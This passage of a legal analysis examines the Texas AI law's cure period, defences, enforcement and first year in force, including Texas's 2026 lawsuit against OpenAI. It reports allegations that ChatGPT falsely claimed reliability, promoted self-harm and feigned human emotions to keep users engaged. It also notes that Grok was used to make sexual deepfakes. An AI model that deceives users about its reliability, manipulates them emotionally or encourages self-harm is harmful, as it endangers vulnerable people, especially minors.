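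The court decides whether a violation was curable, but the Act gives no test for deciding this. If curing means stopping the conduct and preventing a repeat, almost any violation is curable. If it means undoing the harm, a violation that led to a suicide or spread intimate images across the internet cannot be cured. The company must decide how to respond to the notice without knowing which view a court will take. The 60-day wait applies in either case.

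### Misuse, discovery and undeployed systems

Under Section 552.105, a defendant may not be found liable if another person uses its AI system in a prohibited way. This protects the maker of a general-purpose model when a customer misuses it. Read literally, it would also protect the maker of an app designed solely to create illegal deepfakes, since the users create them. A court would probably reject that reading because it would leave the ban on developing such apps with little effect.

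A defendant is also not liable if it "discovers a violation" through feedback, testing (including deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave), following state agency guidelines or, subject to a condition, internal review. The March 2025 version of this defence applied only if the defendant "discovers and cures" the violation. The final version requires only discovery, so a defendant that found a violation in testing and did not fix it could still claim the defence.

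The feedback route has also expanded. It originally covered feedback that a company encouraged its users or deployers to provide, but it now covers feedback from any "person who believes a violation has occurred", which could include the Attorney General. If the official notice counted as feedback, every recipient would have a defence and the penalties would be almost useless. A court therefore has good reason to require that the company discover the violation before the notice arrives.

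This defence is poorly suited to bans that require intent, because a company usually knows its own intent without testing. It is more useful where a rogue employee acted without the company's knowledge, or where the Act requires no intent, as with a missing disclosure or a breach of CUBI.

The Attorney General cannot seek a civil penalty over a system that nobody has deployed, but may still seek an injunction. The March version of the bill defined "deploy" as "to put into effect or commercialize", but the Act does not define the word, so it is unclear whether releasing a model for download counts as deployment.

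### The NIST clause

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, with a companion profile for generative AI. Under the Act's discovery defence, a defendant that substantially complies with the latest version of the profile, or with another recognised framework for managing AI risk, can rely on discovering a violation through "an internal review process".

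Compliance with the NIST profile is therefore a condition of the defence only when a company discovers its violation through an internal review. A company that discovers the violation through user feedback or testing does not need to follow the profile, and this clause does not protect a company that follows the profile but never discovers its violation. The House committee's analysis states the condition more clearly than the enacted sentence, listing "an internal review process, if the defendant substantially complies" with a framework.

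The rebuttable presumption of reasonable care applies to everyone, whether or not they follow NIST. The discovery defence is a separate provision that rules out liability altogether. Some legal commentary merges the two into a broader safe harbour. For example, Driscoll (2026), in *Texas AI Law at 6 Months*, writes that companies receive the presumption if they substantially comply with NIST or find violations through internal testing.

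Driscoll offers sounder practical advice in recommending that companies organise their records around the information the Attorney General can demand. Doing so would help them answer a demand and might support a claim of lawful intent. But the state still has to prove a violation when a company lacks such records, so Driscoll is wrong to suggest that the company would be defenceless.

### The leftover presumption of reasonable care

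The Act presumes that a person "used reasonable care as required under this chapter", though the state can try to prove otherwise. However, no ban or disclosure rule in the chapter requires reasonable care.

The phrase is left over from the duty of care in the October 2024 draft. Companies that met the draft's other duties, such as writing reports and impact assessments, earned the presumption, and HB 1709 kept this arrangement. The March 2025 bill removed the duty of care but kept the presumption for companies that had complied with their duties in preventing banned uses. The House committee then deleted that condition too.

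The presumption may now have no effect. A defendant could cite it as a sign of harmless intent, but someone can work carefully and still intend to do something unlawful. The presumption could matter more in a case that doesn't require proof of intent, if a defendant persuaded a court that the Legislature must have meant it to have some effect.

### Licensing agencies, the testing programme and the advisory council

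If a violator holds a state licence, registration or certificate, the agency that issued it may also suspend or revoke it, put the holder on probation, or impose a penalty of up to $100,000. The Attorney General's own penalties can be much higher, although the Texas Tribune reported $100,000 as the maximum fine under the bill.

The agency can impose a sanction only if the Attorney General's case has led to a finding of violation and the Attorney General recommends further action. A doctor who cures a missing AI disclosure within 60 days therefore faces no sanction under this section, and a settlement without a finding of violation would probably rule one out too.

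Companies in the state's testing programme, which can last up to 36 months, must still obey the bans and disclosure rules, and the Attorney General can sue those that don't. Because participants may deploy their systems during a test, the protection for undeployed systems will not always cover them.

The Texas Artificial Intelligence Council, a seven-member advisory body, can issue reports and recommendations, but the Act forbids it to adopt binding rules or guidance, so it cannot settle the Act's unclear terms. HB 1709 would have let the council set standards for ethical AI development. The Act also gives the Attorney General no rulemaking power, so binding interpretations will have to come from courts, which will not rule on violations that are cured.

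The Act gives companies only a limited way to ask a court whether their conduct is legal. It lets "a defendant in an action" request an expedited hearing or a declaratory judgment if the defendant believes in good faith that it has not violated the Act. Texas antitrust law, by contrast, lets a business that is unsure whether a planned action is legal sue the state for an answer in advance.

### Should victims be able to sue?

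The main argument for the Act's approach is that it can stop harmful conduct quickly. A company that fixes its system within 60 days has done much of what a court would order, without the expense of a trial, which could be considerable. The Attorney General's office told the Legislative Budget Board it would need $4 million a year for consultants and expert witnesses on AI. A single enforcer can also apply the law consistently across the state. Private plaintiffs might bring speculative cases, especially since intent is easy to allege and a company may have to hand over thousands of documents to disprove it.

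People harmed by a violation get no remedy under the Act. Penalties go to the state, and the Act does not provide for restitution. Victims can still sue under other laws that allow it, but under section 552.101 the Act provides no basis for a private claim under "any other law." That wording seems intended to stop plaintiffs from using a violation of the Act to support a different claim.

The October 2024 draft gave the Legislature a middle option, a limited right to sue for injunctions but not damages. This would have let victims sue to stop a harmful practice themselves, while giving lawyers less reason to bring weak cases. The worry about speculative lawsuits is a better argument against damages than against this narrower right.

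The cure period is harder to defend for the bans that require intent. It makes sense for honest mistakes, such as a clinic forgetting to update its patient forms. But these bans already exclude honest mistakes, so a second chance most helps those who broke the law on purpose. The best defense is that the Attorney General may be wrong about someone's intent, and the cure period lets a company change its product without a long fight over its motives.

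Enforcement also depends heavily on one elected official, the Attorney General, who may investigate a complaint but does not have to. If the office declines, nobody else can bring the case. Licensing agencies also need the Attorney General's recommendation before they can impose sanctions. This dependence is especially awkward when the alleged violator is part of the state government, which some of the strictest bans target. Penalties apply to "a person", and the Act does not explicitly say whether that includes a public agency, although the disclosure section uses "person" to refer to agencies. If it does, a state agency that lost would owe the penalty to the state.

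## The first year in force: enforcement through older laws and pressure from Washington, 2026

The Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Because of the 60-day cure period, Attorney General Ken Paxton could not have sued anyone under it before March. By early June, Paxton had filed no lawsuit under the Act and no court had imposed a penalty, according to Driscoll. The advisory council had issued no guidance, and the testing programme had announced no participants. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, also found no public enforcement action by mid-year. Paxton's most ambitious AI case, brought against OpenAI in October, relies on older laws.

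The attorney general's office may still have used the Act privately. The Act doesn't require it to announce notices of violation, and a company that cures a violation has good reason not to publicize it. But neither Driscoll nor Secure Privacy reports a notice or a cure, so any private use is speculation.

### The complaint page

The Attorney General had until 1 September to open an online complaint page, and seems to have done so early, though without a page devoted to the Act. *Here's what you need to know before you file a complaint*, on a June 2026 development version of the office's website, offers a general form for deceptive business practices and a privacy form for misuse of personal information and "complaints related to artificial intelligence (AI) systems". Secure Privacy dates the portal to 1 January. If that is right, the office could issue investigative demands under the Act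 from the first day.

The Act shares a complaint form with other laws, which could cause disputes. Someone misled by a chatbot might reasonably choose the general form, and the company could then argue that the complaint was not filed through the mechanism the Act requires. The page also invites people with information about violations to email a tip, which would be an even weaker basis for a demand. Complaints are public, so a patient may hesitate to describe an undisclosed use of AI in treatment.

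A second Texas law, Senate Bill 1964 (reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Artificial Intelligence System Complaint Web Page*), has required the Attorney General to run a web page for complaints about AI since September 2025. Any "person" may use it, including a job applicant, and the office must pass the complaints to the state's technology agency, the Department of Information Resources. The Attorney General could use one form for both laws, but a job applicant's complaint might not support a demand under the Act, which requires a complaint from a consumer.

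### Cases under older laws

Paxton began applying consumer law to AI before the Act existed. In September 2024 his office reached a DTPA settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patient records for hospitals, over its claims about the software's accuracy. Driscoll reports that Pieces had to clearly disclose its accuracy figures and how it calculated them, and stop misrepresenting what its products could do. It also had to give customers documents on the software's training data, intended purpose and known limitations.

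Driscoll thinks the terms of the Pieces settlement match the Act's list of information "almost exactly". Both cover the system's purpose, training data, accuracy measures and limitations. The settlement is more useful to customers, however, because it required Pieces to give them the information, whereas a company that answers a demand under the Act gives it to the Attorney General.

Attorney General Paxton next turned to young people's use of chatbots. In December 2024 he announced investigations of Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, and of several other services popular with minors. He cited the state's data privacy law and the SCOPE Act, a 2023 law on minors' use of digital services, and asserted that both cover minors' interactions with AI products. In August 2025 he opened another investigation, of Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio, for allegedly marketing chatbots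 to children as mental health tools. The law firm Hudson Cook summarised the concern as children mistaking generic responses for real therapy.

The Character.AI matter seems to have led to a lawsuit. Axios' *Texas AG candidate unveils "AI audit" plan* lists the company among those Paxton has sued but does not give the legal basis.

Most of Paxton's technology cases in 2026 were not about AI, but they set the pattern for the one against OpenAI. In May he sued Discord, a messaging platform, under the DTPA and the SCOPE Act. Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* lists the remedies he sought, including age verification, the return of revenue and up to $10,000 per DTPA violation.

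### The lawsuit against OpenAI

On 23 October 2026 Paxton sued several OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, in a Collin County district court, under two older laws rather than the Act. The petition has one count under the DTPA and one under the SCOPE Act, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026), which quotes it at length.

In the DTPA count, Texas alleges that ChatGPT "functions unreliably while falsely representing that reliability" and promotes self-harm although OpenAI presents it as safe. The state also alleges that OpenAI failed to warn of the dangers, and that ChatGPT pretends to have human emotions to win users' trust and keep them engaged.

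Under the SCOPE Act, Texas alleges that OpenAI does nothing to keep children off the free version of ChatGPT. The paid version asks for an age but does not check it. The state also alleges that OpenAI does not verify who a child's parents are or give them the controls the law requires, such as a way to limit the sale of the child's data.

To show harm, Texas relies largely on cases that others have already brought. One concerns a Texas teenager who died in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly said it was safe to combine kratom, a herbal drug, with Xanax. Another concerns a student who questioned ChatGPT before a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. The petition also cites the killing of nine people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, by someone who had talked extensively with ChatGPT. No court has ruled on the Texas allegations.

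Texas is seeking civil penalties of up to $10,000 per DTPA violation, the surrender of OpenAI's gains and an injunction. The injunction would bar minors in Texas from ChatGPT. Smalley (2026) reported in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* that it would also stop the chatbot from giving tips on suicide, eating disorders and violence. OpenAI could not release any new model to Texans until a court-approved independent evaluator had reviewed its safeguards and agreed to the release. Even HB 1709, the broad bill that Texas lawmakers abandoned, would have let companies write their own impact assessments and would not have required outside approval of new models.

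Smalley called the attempt to hold Altman personally liable unusual. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company works with experts to improve ChatGPT and reduce risks, and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

### The Act and the DTPA compared

The DTPA is easier to use against a company like OpenAI than the Act is. The table compares the two, and its DTPA column covers both counts of the OpenAI case because violations of the SCOPE Act count as deceptive trade practices.

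| | The Act | DTPA |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Specific uses of AI and missing disclosures | False, misleading or deceptive business practices |
| Intent | Required by most bans | Not generally required |
| Notice before a lawsuit | 60 days, in writing | At least seven days, with exceptions for emergencies and for a risk that the business will evade the case or destroy evidence |
| If the company stops | A documented cure prevents the lawsuit | The state can still sue |
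| Penalty per violation | $10,000 to $12,000 if curable, $80,000 to $200,000 if not | Up to $10,000 |
| Compensation for victims | None | A court may order it |

Courts and the state have also read the DTPA broadly. Bracewell and Syed (2026), in *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos*, explain that old or obscure statements can violate it even if no consumer relied on them. In its case against the gaming platform Roblox, Texas cited a 2009 blog post and argued that it need not allege any injury to seek civil penalties.

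The Act sets higher penalties than the DTPA, but only slightly higher for violations that a company can cure. For 1,000 such violations, penalties would total between $10 million and $12 million under the Act and up to $10 million under the DTPA. The Act's penalties would be much higher only if a court found the violations uncurable. But the DTPA has no minimum, so a judge who thought the case weak could award very little.

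The petition suggests one reason Paxton chose the older laws, though this is an inference. In it, he blames the harm on OpenAI's misrepresentations and its "careless introduction of ChatGPT to Texas and the world", but carelessness is not enough to violate the Act's incitement ban. Two of the petition's main examples also date from 2025, before the Act was in force.

Timing may have mattered too. Paxton was running for the US Senate, and the election was eleven days away. If the office had sent OpenAI the required notice on 23 October, it would have had to wait until 22 December to add a claim under the Act, and it could not have added one if OpenAI had cured the alleged violation by then.

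A third possibility is that Texas adapted Florida's complaint. The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the two filings share whole sentences, with "Texans" in place of "Floridians". A complaint modelled on Florida's would naturally rest on consumer protection law, which both states have.

The older laws also have weaknesses. Most of the SCOPE Act applies only to services where users can interact socially, create profiles and post content that others can see. A private conversation with a chatbot doesn't obviously fit, though Texas could point to features that let users share chats. Courts have also blocked parts of the act as unconstitutionally vague (The Texas Tribune, 2026), and Paxton has been suing under what remains. The DTPA count seems safer, but the state must still show that OpenAI's public statements were misleading.

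For biometric data, the older law, CUBI, is also stronger than the Act. It allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation and gives companies no right to cure. In July 2024, Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion to settle claims under CUBI that it had used facial recognition without people's consent. The Attorney General would gain little by treating a breach of CUBI as a breach of the Act, because the Act's penalties for curable violations are lower and a company can avoid them by curing the violation.

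The Act still adds something where conduct is harmful but deceives nobody. A DTPA claim might be difficult against a company that openly sold an app for making sexual deepfakes, because the company would be telling its customers the truth. The Act would fit that case much better. It would also be a much better fit for a city that scored its residents, since the DTPA regulates trade and has little to do with most government decisions.

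### Grok and selective enforcement

The lawsuit against OpenAI drew attention to Texas's inaction against Elon Musk, who competes with OpenAI through the chatbot Grok. Users had made sexual deepfakes with Grok from photographs, including photographs of children, and California's attorney general opened an investigation in January 2026. Klibanoff (2026) reported in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Texas had taken no action against Musk by 23 October and that Musk was helping to finance Paxton's Senate campaign.

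Nathan Johnson, the Democratic candidate to succeed Paxton, made this an election issue, telling Axios that Paxton had pursued many technology giants but "leaves alone anyone affiliated with Elon Musk". Paxton's office did not respond to Axios.

The Act partly excuses Paxton's inaction, because its ban on AI for sexual deepfakes applies only where producing them is the sole intent, and Grok has many other uses. But that does not explain why the office didn't use the DTPA, as it did against OpenAI. If Grok's makers had described it as safe, the state could have made much the same argument that the product did not match its description. None of this proves that Musk's money influenced Paxton, and the office may have investigated without announcing it.

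### The threat from Washington

The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that worried Governor Abbott when he signed the Act never became law. The US Senate removed it from a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump issued an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous and to make states with such laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

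An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Either the task force would have to persuade a court that the law was unconstitutional or conflicted with federal law, or Congress would have to pass a statute overriding it.

Driscoll argues that the Act is less exposed than Colorado's law because it forbids conduct and does not prescribe a process. Driscoll describes the task force's targets as laws that make companies alter truthful outputs or test for bias. Suppose a lender's model predicts defaults accurately but gives one ethnic group lower scores on average. Under a law against disparate impact, the lender might have to change the scores, which the Trump administration regards as forcing the model to produce false results. The administration's order named Colorado's law as an example. In Texas, the unequal scores alone could not prove a violation, so the lender would have less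 reason to change them.

The Act also requires few statements from private companies. Colorado's original law relied on impact assessments and other documents, which a company might challenge as compelled speech under the First Amendment. The Texas law's main notice duty applies to government agencies. If its health-care disclosure rule covers private clinics, they could raise a similar objection, but courts are usually more tolerant of short factual notices.

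Driscoll's argument about the task force is persuasive, but the Act has other constitutional risks. Its incitement ban covers systems that aim to "encourage" crime, even if the crime is not imminent. Since 1969 the Supreme Court has generally protected people who advocate lawbreaking unless they intend to cause it imminently and are likely to succeed. A developer could rely on that rule if a court treated a chatbot's output as protected speech. The Act's intent requirement would help the state defend the ban, but might not be enough.

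The Texas law also now differs less from Colorado's. According to Secure Privacy, Colorado rewrote its law in May 2026, replacing the duty of care and the impact assessments with narrower disclosure rules that take effect in January 2027. Driscoll suggested in June that other states might copy Texas if the federal task force defeated Colorado's "prescriptive framework" in court, but Colorado's legislature had already removed much of that framework.

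Washington may find general consumer law harder to displace than any AI statute. The DTPA applies to every business and does not mention AI, so a federal law aimed at state AI rules could easily leave it in place. Paxton is using the DTPA to seek approval rights over OpenAI's new models, which would restrict the company far more than the Act does. A federal ban on state AI laws might therefore remove the milder Act but leave the DTPA, which is the law Texas actually enforces.

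### A new Attorney General

Johnson, a state senator from Dallas and a corporate litigator, won the election for Attorney General on 3 November 2026. Klibanoff (2026), in *Nathan Johnson wins Texas attorney general’s office in big upset*, reported that no Democrat had led the agency in almost 30 years. The Republican candidate, Mayes Middleton, had promised to continue Paxton's conservative litigation, while Johnson promised to focus on ordinary duties such as consumer protection, according to a Texas Tribune report reposted by San Angelo LIVE! as *In Major Upset, Nathan Johnson Takes Texas Attorney General’s Office for Democrats* (2026).

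Johnson has a more detailed position on AI than most new attorneys general would have. During the campaign, Johnson promised to review the state's consumer protection, competition and employment laws in an "AI audit" and produce recommendations for the Legislature within 30 days of taking office. Johnson told Axios that AI is changing so quickly that laws that seemed adequate three years ago are already badly out of date.

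That criticism extends to HB 149, which Johnson must have voted for, since the Senate has 31 members and passed it 31 to 0. Johnson now thinks the state's AI laws fall short; for example, employers need not tell workers when they use AI to decide whom to fire. The Act would need more than a small change to cover this, because neither its disclosure section nor its definition of a consumer was written for the workplace. Lawmakers might find it easier to require this disclosure through employment law.

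The timing favours an attempt in 2027. The Legislature meets in January, and a review finished within 30 days would reach lawmakers before the March deadline for filing most bills. Driscoll predicted in June, before the election, that the Act would be the same in two years. *Democrats seize power in Texas, ending decades of GOP dominance* (Klibanoff and Mahajan, 2026) reports that every Republican running statewide lost, including Abbott, who signed the Act, and Paxton, who was running for the Senate. Johnson will still need the agreement of lawmakers, many of whom voted for the narrow version less than two years ago.

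Johnson can change enforcement without the Legislature. As the new Attorney General, Johnson will inherit the OpenAI case and can narrow it, settle it or send a notice under the Act. Johnson could also investigate Grok, having promised not to be "selective" in enforcing the law. If the federal task force challenges the Act, Johnson, who has promised to sue the Trump administration when it oversteps in Texas, will be responsible for defending it.
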